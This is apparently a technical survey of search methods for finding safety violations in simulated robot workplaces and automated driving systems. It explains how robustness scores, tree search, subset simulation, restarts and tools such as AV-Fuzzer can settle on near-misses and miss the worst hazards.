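Robustness is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it. The search therefore tries to lower robustness, and the risk measure is robustness with its sign reversed. This works well with a single condition. If the limit is 120 km/h, a car that reaches 100 km/h has a robustness of 20, and one that reaches 115 km/h has a robustness of 5.

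Measuring risk is harder when a requirement has two conditions. Suppose that speed must stay below 120 km/h and engine speed below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and that this car can never exceed 118 km/h. For simplicity, each row of the table assumes that both quantities peak at the values shown.

| Speed (km/h) | Engine speed (rpm) | Speed margin | Engine margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
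| 40 | 3,000 | 80 | 1,500 | 80 |
| 40 | 4,400 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 20 |
| 118 | 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 40 | 4,600 | 80 | −100 | −100 |

If a search starts from the first row and increases the road speed, the robustness value falls from 80 to 20 and then to 2, where it stops because the car has reached its top speed. The violation occurs at high engine speed and low road speed. But at 40 km/h, the value stays at 80 as the engine speed rises from 3,000 to 4,420 rpm, and it falls below the near-miss's value of 2 only above 4,498 rpm. A search guided by the robustness value is therefore likely to stay at 118 km/h.

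The minimum compares 2 km/h with 100 rpm as if they were the same kind of quantity. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the *scale problem*. It also affects requirements with "or", which take the larger value. One of their examples requires a car to travel faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm. In logical terms, either the engine must stay at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed must exceed 20 km/h, so at each moment the value is

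max(4,000 − rpm, speed − 20)

At 2,000 rpm, this value is 2,000 whether the car travels at 60 km/h or 30 km/h, so it gives the search no information about the car's speed. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance 60 times larger, even though the car's behavior would be the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding or multiplying the margins doesn't solve the problem.

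Most industrial requirements, they write, consist of a trigger and a countermeasure that must follow it. For example, a rule might require a robot to slow down whenever somebody crosses a light curtain. To break such a rule, a search has to produce the trigger and prevent the countermeasure in the same run, but the robustness value may reflect progress on only one of them.

### Rescaling the conditions

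Converting both margins to a common scale looks like an easy fix. In the example with the top speed of 118 km/h, one could divide each margin by its limit. The near-miss then has a value of 2/120, or 0.017, and the run at 40 km/h and 4,400 rpm has a value of 100/4,500, or 0.022. These values are close, and a slightly higher engine speed would make the second run's value the lower of the two.

But Zhang and colleagues found a case in which rescaling made matters much worse. They used a standard computer model of an automatic transmission and required speed to stay below a limit and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. Then they multiplied the speed signal and its limit by the same factor, which leaves the requirement unchanged but alters the robustness values. For each factor, they ran 30 searches with Breach, an established falsification tool, and 30 with a method of their own. With the speed limit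 set at 134, the searches found a violation this often:

| Factor applied to speed | Breach: successes in 30 | Zhang and colleagues' method: successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

Multiplying speed by 10, as a tester might do to correct the imbalance, brought the two quantities to a similar size. But Breach's average across five versions of the requirement with different speed limits fell from 11.2 successes to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues monitored the searches and saw that Breach was trying to push the engine past 4,780 rpm, which is impossible in this model, even though the speed limit could be broken.

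With a factor of 0.01, by contrast, speed margins are so small that they almost always determine the minimum. The search then focuses on the one condition that can fail. But to choose this factor, a tester would have to know already which condition that is, and the search is meant to find that out. Rescaling requires no extra simulation runs, but a wrong guess can hide the hazard completely.

### Searching each condition separately

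Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids comparing the margins. It treats the two conditions as two slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in machine learning called the *multi-armed bandit*. In each round, the algorithm chooses one condition and tries to violate it while ignoring the other. It prefers the condition on which it has made more progress, with a bonus for the one it has tried less often. Progress is the share of the margin that the search has removed:

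gain = (largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far

Because the gain is a ratio, it does not depend on the unit. Cutting a margin from 80 to 20 km/h gives a gain of 0.75, and so does the same cut in metres per second. This explains why the success rate hardly changed in the right-hand column of the table.

An "and" requirement fails if either condition fails, but an "or" requirement fails only if both conditions fail at the same moment. For an "or" requirement, the algorithm therefore scores one condition only at moments when the run already violates the other. If such moments rarely occur, the algorithm has little information to guide the search.

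The bandit method also did better than Breach on requirements that the researchers had not rescaled. On one group of transmission requirements, it averaged 29.2 successes in 30, compared with 20.2 for Breach. The advantage disappeared when the scale suited Breach. With speed multiplied by 0.01, Breach averaged 30 successes on five versions of that requirement and the bandit method averaged 29.4. On the hardest version of a fuel-control requirement, in its original units, Breach succeeded 6 times in 30 and the bandit method 5. Once the search is working on the right condition, separating the conditions does not make a rare violation easier to reach.

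The bandit method can also favour a near-miss. In the earlier example, pushing the car to 118 km/h reduces the speed margin from 80 to 2, a gain of 0.975. If the search has also raised the engine speed from 3,000 to 3,900 rpm, that margin has fallen from 1,500 to 600, a gain of 0.6. Speed has the higher gain although it can never break its limit. The bonus for the neglected condition eventually sends the search back to the engine, so the search wastes runs but doesn't get stuck permanently.

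Zhang and colleagues' method handles two conditions, and they leave longer requirements to future work. Testing many requirements one after another also takes a new search for each. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) reduces this work by building a simplified model of the system from earlier runs and reusing it for the next requirement. The best version of Waga's method found violations of more requirements on average than Breach did, and it scaled much better as the number of requirements grew. The simplified model can be wrong, so the program has to confirm each violation in the full simulator.

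### Keeping several scores apart

Another fix is to give the search several scores instead of one. Multi-objective search ranks one run above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the two-condition example, the run at 118 km/h has margins of 2 and 1,500, and the run at 40 km/h and 4,400 rpm has margins of 80 and 100. Each run has the smaller margin on one condition, so the search keeps both and can continue towards the engine limit. In the robot workplace, separate scores for closeness, robot speed and contact force could likewise let the search keep both a fast pass and a gentle touch.

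Keeping many unbeaten runs leaves fewer simulations for improving each one, and some of those runs will be near-misses that do not lead to a worse hazard. Testers of driving systems already use this approach. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), for example, defines its search problem with several scores. Hauer and colleagues explain how to build such a list but do not compare its results with those of a single score, so the evidence here is weaker than for the bandit method.

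Hauer and colleagues also show how to nest several goals in a single score. Their main example is a motorway scenario with ten adjustable parameters, such as the starting positions and speeds of three other cars. They want the automated car to change lanes behind one car while another changes lanes behind it. The score measures the remaining safety distance only when a run meets all these conditions. Otherwise the run receives a large penalty, which shrinks as the run gets closer to the intended manoeuvre.

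It matters that the penalty shrinks, because a constant penalty would give the search no direction and make it behave like random selection. A follow-up paper, *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021), extends the approach to intersections.

Nesting keeps the search from wasting runs on traffic in which nobody changes lanes, but it also pushes some violations down the ranking. In the motorway example, penalties start at about 1,000 and lower scores rank higher. Suppose the two lane changes happen a few seconds apart and the automated car comes 20 metres too close to the car ahead. That run scores above 1,000, while a harmless run with the intended timing and 50 metres to spare scores 50. Hauer and colleagues accept this restriction because they expect certification authorities to require tests of each type of manoeuvre,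 and because a search over all traffic may be infeasible. A tester using such a score therefore needs either separate searches for the other manoeuvres or a check for violations in every run, whatever its score.

### More detail and higher severity

A more detailed score can also hinder a search. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tested a search that fits a statistical model to earlier runs and uses it to choose the next one. The parameter space contained two separate critical zones. One measure was a yes/no value taken from the solver's status, and the other was the car's maximum sideways displacement, a continuous value.

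When the search used a rule that favours points likely to improve on the best result so far, it failed to find both zones in 5 of 10 attempts with the continuous measure and in 2 of 10 with the yes/no value. The yes/no value gave the model no new information until the search reached a critical zone, so the search kept exploring uncertain areas. With ten attempts each, the difference in failures could be due to chance. With a more exploratory rule, the continuous measure gave the most consistent results, so the ranking also depended on the search rule. Sideways displacement and solver status are also different quantities, so displacement may not be highest where the solver fails.

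To find the worst hazard, a search needs a score that keeps changing once a limit is exceeded. Many measures already provide one. In Huck and colleagues' formula, contact at 150 per cent of the permitted force scores 2.5 and contact at 300 per cent scores 4. Robustness values, once negative, keep falling as a violation gets worse. But the searches make little use of scores beyond the limit. Huck and colleagues' algorithm moves to another sequence of worksteps as soon as the score exceeds 1.7, and the standard procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe ends at the first negative value.

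Testers would benefit from a rising score only if they let the search continue after a violation. The search would then use some of its budget to make a known hazard worse instead of finding a different one. It would also favour extreme collisions, where a simplified estimate of contact force may be least reliable. With two conditions, the scale problem also occurs past the limit, because exceeding the engine limit by 100 rpm gives a lower value than exceeding the speed limit by 50 km/h. A score that rises past the limit also leaves the order below it unchanged, so the contact at 60 per cent still ranks above the fast pass. Neither Huck and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether continuing the search after a violation uncovers worse hazards.

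*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranks test cases by how few driving policies, meaning rules for choosing the car's actions, would handle them safely. A close pass that almost any policy would handle safely ranks low, and a situation that leaves only one safe response ranks high, whatever the distance between the cars. This is closer to what a tester wants to know than a gap in metres, but calculating it requires knowing which policies are safe in each case. Because the ranking reflects difficulty rather than injury, an awkward low-speed manoeuvre can still rank above an easily avoided crash at 100 km/h.

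## How the search algorithm and its budget keep it at a near-miss

Even if the risk measure gives the worst hazard the highest score, the search can run out of budget before finding it. Whether it finds the hazard in time depends on which earlier runs the algorithm builds on. Local improvement, tree search and subset simulation (a sampling method) choose these runs differently, but each can use most of its budget searching away from the worst hazard.

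### Improving one behaviour at a time

A simulator returns a score but no formula showing which direction raises it. Huck and colleagues therefore used the Nelder-Mead method, which needs only the scores, in their study of a worker who carries parts to a robot. The method keeps one more trial point than there are parameters. At each step, it drops the worst point and tries a replacement on the opposite side of the others. If no replacement helps, it moves the other points towards the best one.

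An invented example with one parameter, the worker's walking speed, shows how this can go wrong. The scores follow the formula Huck and colleagues used, in which contact above 70 per cent of the force limit counts as unsafe.

| Walking speed | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Worker touches the arm at 60 per cent of the force limit | 1.60 |
| 1.2 m/s | Worker arrives between two movements, half a metre from the arm | 0.61 |
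| 1.4 m/s | Arm hits the worker at 150 per cent of the limit | 2.50 |

A search that starts with speeds of 0.95 and 1.05 metres per second converges on the permitted contact, while one that starts with 1.0 and 1.4 finds the hazard immediately. Widely spaced trial points can skip over a dip in the score, but the tester doesn't know in advance how wide the dip is.

Huck and colleagues varied three parameters, the walking speed and two coordinates for the part, with at most eight runs per sequence. The usual form of Nelder-Mead needs four starting points for three parameters, so half of those runs would be spent evaluating the starting points. The other four can move the search only a short way. The method also cannot change the order of the worksteps. If the hazard appears only when the worker waits before picking up a part, no walking speed will expose it in a sequence without that wait.

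The advantage of the eight-run cap is that the algorithm moves on to another sequence after eight runs if it cannot turn a near-miss into a violation.

### Averages in a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search has no such cap and can return to the same branch for as long as the budget lasts. In the robot-cell experiments, Huck and colleagues printed this rule for choosing which known action to revisit. The algorithm takes the action a with the highest value of

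Q(s, a) + c√(N(s) / N(s, a))

Here s is the current situation, and Q(s, a) is the average score of runs that took action a from there. N(s) counts all visits to that situation, and N(s, a) counts the visits in which the worker took action a. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours actions that the search has tried less often. The constant c sets the balance between them.

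After each run, the algorithm updates the average for every action along the route:

Q ← Q + (q − Q) / N(s, a)

where q is the run's total reward from that point on.

Averaging can bury a hazard. Imagine two branches. The first always ends in a contact at 90 per cent of the force limit, which earns −1.11. The second earns −5 in 95 per cent of its runs and reaches a violation in the other 5 per cent. If a violation is worth R_E, the second branch averages

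0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × R_E

This exceeds −1.11 only if R_E is more than about 73. Until the first violation, the second branch averages −5 whatever R_E is.

A hazard search needs to find only one violation, but the average measures how well a branch does when the algorithm chooses later actions largely at random. If a hazard needs three particular actions in a row after the branch begins, only one in 46,656 (36³) random continuations contains them. Ranking branches by their best run would not help the second branch either, because its best score before any violation is still −5.

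The search also limits how many different actions it tries in each situation. It adds a new action only while the number already tried there is below k·N(s)^α, where k and α are settings. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, 320 runs would try only 18 of the 36 possible first actions. This lets the search look further ahead along the branches it has, but leaves other actions untried.

### Guarantees that need unlimited runs

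The standard selection rule for MCTS, known as UCT, has a logarithm that is absent from the printed one:

Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

In the same two-branch example, if c is 1 and the first run of the second branch scores −5, the search tries that branch again after about 25 visits under the printed rule, compared with more than three million under the standard rule. The missing logarithm may be a misprint or a deliberate choice, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper will get a search that explores far more than standard MCTS with the same value of c.

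Even with more exploration, the search could still miss the violation. With c = 1, the printed rule gives the second branch about 4 per cent of the visits, or roughly 13 of 320 runs. If each of those runs has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the violation, the search misses it about half the time.

The range of the rewards makes it awkward to choose a larger c. The usual theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but these range from −100 for a distant worker to about −1 for a contact near the limit. Setting c to 100 would suit that range, but the printed rule would then split visits between the two branches about 51 to 49, so the search would hardly use the difference in their scores.

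Mathematicians have proved that UCT's chance of picking the best first action approaches certainty as the number of runs grows without limit. The proof relies on the bonus for a neglected branch, which keeps rising until the search returns to it. In this example, the search would return after three million visits, but the budget is 320. Random search has a comparable guarantee, since it will eventually draw the hazardous sequence from the 2.8 trillion possible ones if it keeps drawing.

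### Subset simulation

Structural engineers have studied the same difficulty in another setting. They want to know how likely a building or bridge is to fail under random loads and material properties, and for a sound design the answer may be one in a hundred thousand or less. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by random sampling, with a typical error of 10 per cent, takes a million model runs, as Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones:

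1. Draw, say, 500 random inputs and rank them by how close they come to failure.
2. Keep the best 10 per cent as *seeds*, and make the score of the worst seed the new threshold.
3. From each seed, take small random steps and reject any that fall below the threshold, until there are 500 samples again.
4. Repeat until at least 10 per cent of the samples are failures.

Each round keeps a tenth of the samples, so if 10 per cent of the samples fail after three rounds, the estimated failure probability is one in 10,000. This estimate takes fewer than 2,000 runs but is less precise than one from a million random samples. The saving depends on the kept samples leading to the main failure region. The search drops any input outside the top tenth, even if small changes to it would have led there.

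Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, built a set of counterexamples to show when this happens. The simplest has two components, and the system fails if either one does. Two inputs, u₁ and u₂, vary around zero on a standard bell curve. The margin left before failure is the smaller of g₁ and g₂:

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
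- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

The first component fails when u₁ exceeds 4, and the second when u₂ exceeds 5. The first failure is about 110 times as likely, so it accounts for almost all the risk. Near ordinary inputs, however, g₁ falls slowly and g₂ falls fast, and this pattern reverses only further out.

The next table, calculated from these formulas, shows the share of inputs with a margin at or below a given value that lie on the u₁ side, which leads to the more likely failure.

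| Margin left | Share on the route to the main failure region |
|---|---|
| 0.685 (first threshold) | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0 (failure) | 99% |

Nearly half of the first seeds lie on the route that leads to almost every actual failure. By the time the margin has fallen to 0.3, only about one sample in 200 is on that route. To reach those failures, the algorithm has to keep a few samples there, even though it selects against them along the way.

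In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the method on this function 100 times with 500 samples per level. In 77 runs, no samples reached the neighbourhood of the most likely failure. This is probably because, by the formulas, the expected number of seeds on the right route at the second selection is only about 0.47 out of 50. If the samples were independent, 62 per cent of runs would have no seeds on that route. The actual samples come in chains of similar inputs, which makes it easier to lose all the samples on the route at once.

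The 100 runs averaged 2.4 in 100,000, fairly close to the reference value of 3.2, but almost no single run came near that value. The 77 runs greatly underestimated the probability, and the other 23 tended to overestimate it. An engineer who runs the method once will probably get a low estimate.

More samples would help. With 3,000 per level, the same calculation gives about a 6 per cent chance of losing the route at the second selection. But Kinnear and DiazDelaO point out that nobody can know in advance how many samples an unfamiliar system needs. Wider random steps could also help, but it is similarly hard to know how wide they need to be, and if they are too wide, the algorithm may reject most of them.

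In this field, the "main" failure region is the most probable one, which may not be the most severe. Huck's risk measure does not include likelihood. But the selection step is still relevant to hazard search, because any algorithm that repeatedly keeps only its highest-scoring runs can discard a route that scores poorly at first.

### When the scores do not mislead

Breitung also tested a symmetrical function with four equally likely failure points. No direction scores better than another, so the ranking does not bias the search towards any of them, but only 9 of 50 runs found all four points. Another 29 found three, 11 found two and one found only one. If chance leaves the group of samples near one point with slightly fewer seeds, that group produces fewer samples at the next level and can disappear after several levels.

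A different counterexample has a dip in the score between ordinary inputs and the most likely failure. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) follow the path of steepest improvement from random inputs. On the function with two components, some starting points lead to the main failure region, but the selection later discards them. With the dip in the way, hardly any starting point leads there, so keeping more seeds helps much less.

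Breitung describes the same failure region with two different functions and reports that the estimated failure probability falls from about 3.2 in 100,000 with the first to 2.9 in 10 million with the second. The second function, as printed, should not cause this drop. Throughout the area where the first samples fall, it gives the more likely failure the smaller margin, so the samples should move towards that failure. The rescaling experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence that the form of the score matters.

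Breitung's more practical complaint is that the output doesn't show when a run has ended in the wrong failure region. Subset simulation stops when enough samples are failures, whichever region they are in, so a run that ends in the minor region finishes normally and returns a probability. The two-component function is also difficult for newer methods. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tests a method that divides up the input space and fits a simplified model in each part. Most runs of this method at first overestimated the system's reliability.

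### Niching

Some evolutionary algorithms use *niching* methods, which keep separate groups of samples near separate peaks. The branching method from 2022 applies this idea to subset simulation. It divides the input space into parts and selects the best tenth within each part, so samples on a slow route are compared only with others in the same part.

To decide where to divide, the algorithm runs the model at the midpoint between each pair of samples it checks. If the midpoint is further from failure than both samples, a valley separates them. On the two-component function, the inputs (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8) have margins of 0.67 and 0.5. Their midpoint, (0.9, 0.9), has a margin of 0.76, so the samples belong to different groups. The algorithm links the pairs that have no valley between them, looks for clusters of linked samples, and draws a boundary between the clusters.

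Testing the midpoint of every pair among n samples takes n(n − 1)/2 extra model runs, so 50 extra runs cover only ten samples. The division has to come early, while the two routes have about equal numbers of samples, as they do after the first selection. Ten samples are enough then, but if only one sample in 100 were on the right route, ten would include none from that route about 90 per cent of the time.

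Kinnear and DiazDelaO found that branching gave more accurate estimates than ordinary subset simulation with the same number of model runs, at every setting they tried on this function. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when they added 48 irrelevant inputs, which make the boundary harder to draw. They also counted how many of the four equal peaks of Himmelblau's function, a standard optimization test, each method found. Branching found more in all cases with two inputs and in all but one with 50. These functions are quick to compute and have known answers, and the count of model runs leaves out the time that clustering takes. With many branches, a promising one can still receive no seeds and die out.

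The 2026 method works more directly, following one chain of samples at a time until it reaches a failure or stops making progress. It then stores the failure or the best point it found. Later chains must stay out of any area that no valley separates from a stored point. Because the method also stores dead ends, the search cannot return to the hill of a near-miss it has already found. If it can no longer find an unexplored starting point among ordinary inputs, it adds random noise to reach more distant ones.

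Kinnear and DiazDelaO show one run on each function in their published demonstration. The run on the two-component function found both failure regions, with one sample each. The run on the function with the dip found all four regions, some of them more than once. Kinnear and DiazDelaO also report that the full method consistently avoided the failures of earlier methods on several functions with many peaks.

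The midpoint test is deliberately crude. With three equal, evenly spaced peaks in a row, the midpoint between the outer two falls on the middle one, so the test detects no valley. A search that has stored one outer peak will then exclude the other. Testing more points along the line would detect the valleys but take more runs.

Robot workplaces add a complication because two sequences of discrete actions have no obvious midpoint. If testers described the worker's path by coordinates instead, the path halfway between a route around the left end of a sensor mat and a route around the right end would cross the mat. The robot would stop and the score would fall, so the algorithm would treat the two routes as separate places to search. Neither paper by Kinnear and DiazDelaO tests a robot workplace.

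### Dividing a few hundred runs

The workflow study by Huck and colleagues shows how a small budget forces the same kind of selection. The worker had four possible worksteps: moving between stations, picking up a part, waiting and putting the part down. Six worksteps in a row give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Most are impossible, because a worker cannot put down a part they have not picked up. A simple table of allowed steps removed these before any simulation, leaving 266 sequences.

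The search first tested sequences at the usual speed and part position, starting with those closest to the expected workflow. It measured closeness as the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn the expected sequence into the tested one. A basic error meant adding, omitting or replacing a step, or swapping two neighbouring steps. Huck and colleagues reasoned that real mistakes are usually small departures from the plan.

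The ten searches per method varied in how many hazardous sequences they found and in how far those sequences lay from the plan:

| Search | Average with 300 runs (range) | Average errors from plan | Average with 500 runs (range) | Average errors from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, highest score first | 16.9 (14–19) | 2.6 | 34.0 (30–38) | 3.2 |
| Random draw weighted by score | 11.9 (10–16) | 2.7 | 23.7 (21–27) | 3.0 |
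| Random search | 17.2 (9–24) | 3.0 | 26.7 (24–29) | 3.1 |

With 500 runs, even the worst search with strict priority beat the best random search. With 300 runs, strict priority had no advantage on average, although its results varied less and the hazards it found were closer to normal work.

The budget probably explains much of this. The guided searches could use up to 60 per cent of their runs for a first look at the sequences. With 500 runs, the first look covers all 266 sequences and leaves 234 runs for follow-up, enough to give 29 sequences the full eight runs each. With 300 runs, the first look leaves out the 86 sequences furthest from the expected workflow, so the search may never encounter a hazard that requires several mistakes together. Random search with 300 runs also tries about 180 different sequences on average, but it draws them from the whole list and varies speed and position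 from the start.

Huck and colleagues then fixed the budget at 266 runs and varied the share that went to the first look. They ran three searches at each setting and found the most hazards at shares of 0.4 and 0.6.

| Share for the first look | Sequences seen | Runs left | Sequences with a full follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 106 | 160 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 159 | 107 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 266 | 0 | 0 |

If the share is too small, the search follows up the best of a poor selection. If it is too large, the search covers many sequences but cannot identify which of them become dangerous at a different walking speed. Huck and colleagues stress that the best share depends on the problem. Three searches per setting are too few to tell whether 0.4 or 0.6 works better. A workplace where timing is critical might need a lower share than one where the order of the steps matters most.

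It is also unclear how many hazardous sequences the best search missed. Huck and colleagues did not test all 266 sequences exhaustively because that would have taken too much computing time, so the average of 34 hazardous sequences found by the search could be nearly all of the hazardous ones or a small part of them.

### Stopping at the first violation

The workflow search stops running a sequence once a version of it has exceeded the limit. This suits the aim of finding as many hazardous sequences as possible, since more runs on a known one would not raise the count. But the recorded severity then depends on which version happens to exceed the limit first.

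Suppose a sequence scores 1.75 on its first run, which means a contact at 75 per cent of the force limit. The search records it and moves on, although the same sequence might have produced a contact at 300 per cent at a faster walking speed. Another sequence that scores 2.2 on its first run would look more serious in the log, although its worst version may be much milder. Sequences that Nelder-Mead pushes over the limit in small steps will tend to stop just above it, however much higher the force could go.

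An engineer who relies on these figures may choose too weak a remedy. Estimated force rises in proportion to speed, so slowing the robot by 7 per cent reduces the recorded contact from 75 to 70 per cent, which the rule allows. The worst contact would fall only from 300 to 280 per cent. A new search after this change might find the worst contact, but the sequence would now score 1.70 on its first run and would have to compete for follow-up runs with every other sequence that produced a permitted contact.

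The robot-cell searches stopped even earlier, because Huck and colleagues ended each run at the first unsafe state. For example, if an arm touched a worker's hand at slightly over the limit, the simulation would stop before the arm could pin the hand against the table.

Finishing the run would take little extra computation, because the simulator has already reached the dangerous moment. Measuring the worst version of a sequence takes more. If Nelder-Mead crosses the limit on its third run, using the other five to increase the force takes more than half of the runs that another sequence would receive.

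## Restarts, wider search and rewards for different behaviour

The simplest remedy for a search that keeps ending at a near-miss is to start it again from somewhere else. If a share p of all starting behaviours lies in the hazard's basin of attraction, n independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of reaching the hazard at least once, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

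With p at 2 per cent, this gives 149 restarts. If each local search takes eight simulation runs, the cap in Huck and colleagues' workflow study, the total is 1,192 runs.

Whether a tester has time for that depends mainly on the simulator's speed. Each behaviour in the robot-cell experiments lasted 1.6 seconds, so simulating 1,192 of them in real time would take about half an hour. Full driving software is much slower. Runs in *AV-FUZZER*, by Li, Li and colleagues, took an average of 3.6 minutes each, and at that speed the same search would take three days.

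| Share of starting behaviours that lead to the hazard | Restarts for a 95 per cent chance | Runs, at eight each | Time at 3.6 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 232 | 14 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 1,192 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,960 | 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 239,648 | 600 days |

A basin can easily cover as little as a tenth of a per cent of starting points when a behaviour has many parameters. One that spans half the range of every parameter covers 12.5 per cent of starting points with three parameters but only 0.1 per cent with ten. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that eight runs are enough to get from anywhere in the basin to the hazard.

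Restarts also have to beat plain random search, which would use the same eight runs to try eight unrelated behaviours. They do so only if the basin is more than about eight times as large as the set of behaviours that break the limit. Restarts therefore suit a hazard when scores rise towards it from a wide range of behaviours, but not when it appears only at a single moment and the scores around it are flat.

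If 95 per cent of starting points lead to the same near-miss, about 142 of the 149 restarts will end there, so most of the runs will only lead back to it. A tester can save runs by abandoning poor starts early, or by choosing new starts that differ from the old ones.

### A local search inside a global one

One way to give up early is to start a local search only from behaviours that already look dangerous:

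1. A global method draws a behaviour from anywhere in the space and simulates it.
2. If the score is far from a violation, the method draws another.
3. If the score passes a set threshold, the global search pauses and a local search starts from that behaviour.
4. The local search makes small improvements until it finds a violation, stops improving or uses up its allowance.
5. The global search resumes.

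In *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) used simulated annealing for global search and gradient descent for local search. Simulated annealing changes the current behaviour at random, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can leave a local optimum. Gradient descent finds the moment when the run came closest to the target set, works out from the system's equations how each input affected the system's position at that moment, and adjusts all the inputs together to reduce the distance.

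They tested the combination on a simulated vehicle driven by two off-centre thrusters. Each search had to choose 24 numbers, made up of two starting coordinates and 11 settings for each thruster. The target was a rare success, in which the vehicle reached a goal area within ten seconds while avoiding two forbidden areas. This is the same search problem as finding a failure, because a falsification tool can look for a success by trying to violate the opposite requirement. With 100 simulations per search, simulated annealing alone succeeded in 4 of 150 searches, and the combination in 16.

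The descent started only when the robustness value fell below 2.5. Based on Yaghoubi and Fainekos's percentages, about 30 of the plain searches and 41 of the combined ones got that far. Of the searches that did, 13 per cent of the plain ones and 39 per cent of the combined ones succeeded. Local descent therefore helped a lot once a search had come close, but more than 100 of the 150 combined searches never came close enough to use it. A behaviour that scores poorly but lies on the way to the hazard does not trigger the descent.

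The method also needs the equations of the system, which detailed robot and driving simulators rarely provide. Nelder-Mead needs only scores, but with 24 parameters it would use 25 runs scoring its starting points before taking a step.

### Local models that expire

Bayesian optimization chooses each run using a statistical model fitted to the earlier runs. The model predicts the score of any untried behaviour and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A single model of the whole space works poorly when there are many parameters. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) write in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* that such a model also has difficulty learning anything credible when the score is constant over large regions or jumps suddenly.

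Eriksson and colleagues proposed a local alternative in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019). Their algorithm, TuRBO, fits its model only within a *trust region*, a box around the best point found so far. The box grows after several improvements in a row and shrinks after several failures. When the box becomes too small, TuRBO discards it and starts another elsewhere.

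*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists settings under which the box doubles in size after three successes. Its sides start at 0.8, where 1 is a parameter's full range, and the algorithm restarts when they fall below 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. If each reduction halves the sides, seven in a row trigger a restart. A search that has settled on a near-miss will therefore leave it automatically.

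TuRBO can also search several boxes at once and give more runs to the promising ones, much as the bandit method of Zhang and colleagues divides its runs between two conditions. However, *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) points out that the boxes share no information, which wastes runs, and that methods of this type had gained little from using several. A new box can still settle on a near-miss that an earlier box has already abandoned.

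On standard falsification benchmarks, Ramezani and colleagues found that local models significantly improved results on the hard problems. It is less clear why they would help where the score is flat, since narrowing the search region there leaves the score unchanged. In those cases, the benefit may come mostly from the restart.

Ramezani and colleagues also let the tester mark areas where a violation seems likely. In many benchmark problems, violations occur at the extremes of the permitted input ranges, and hints pointing there helped most when the budget was small. The method can eventually discard a wrong hint, but only after using some runs to test it. A robot hazard that depends on a worker arriving at a specific moment could easily lie in the middle of the range of walking speeds, and a hint towards the extremes would then delay finding it.

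### AV-Fuzzer

Li and colleagues put a global search, a local search and restarts into one program, AV-Fuzzer, and tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The program controls other vehicles around the Apollo car, which can change speed, follow their lane or change lanes. Its score is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. The program records the lowest value in each run and looks for behaviours that reduce it.

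The global part is a genetic algorithm. It starts with random manoeuvres, then repeatedly swaps vehicles between behaviours and changes single manoeuvres. More dangerous behaviours are more likely to survive into the next generation, but less dangerous ones still have a small chance.

When a behaviour comes close to a violation, the genetic search pauses and a *local fuzzer* takes over (a fuzzer tests software with randomly altered inputs). It fills a population with copies of the near-miss, doubles the rate of random changes and runs for five generations. If it finds a more dangerous behaviour, that behaviour replaces the near-miss in the main search.

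AV-Fuzzer restarts its search when the score no longer improves on the average of the last five generations. It generates 1,000 random candidates and compares the paths their vehicles would follow with every path it has already tried. The candidates that differ most become the new starting population. The comparison needs no simulation, so it takes almost no time relative to a 3.6-minute run.

Li and colleagues compared this method with random testing and with *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. Each method had ten hours on a motorway and ten on an urban road, enough for about 330 runs in total. They then extended the tests to 200 hours and sorted the violations into types by cause.

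| Method | Motorway violations, 10 hours | Urban violations, 10 hours | Types found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random testing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

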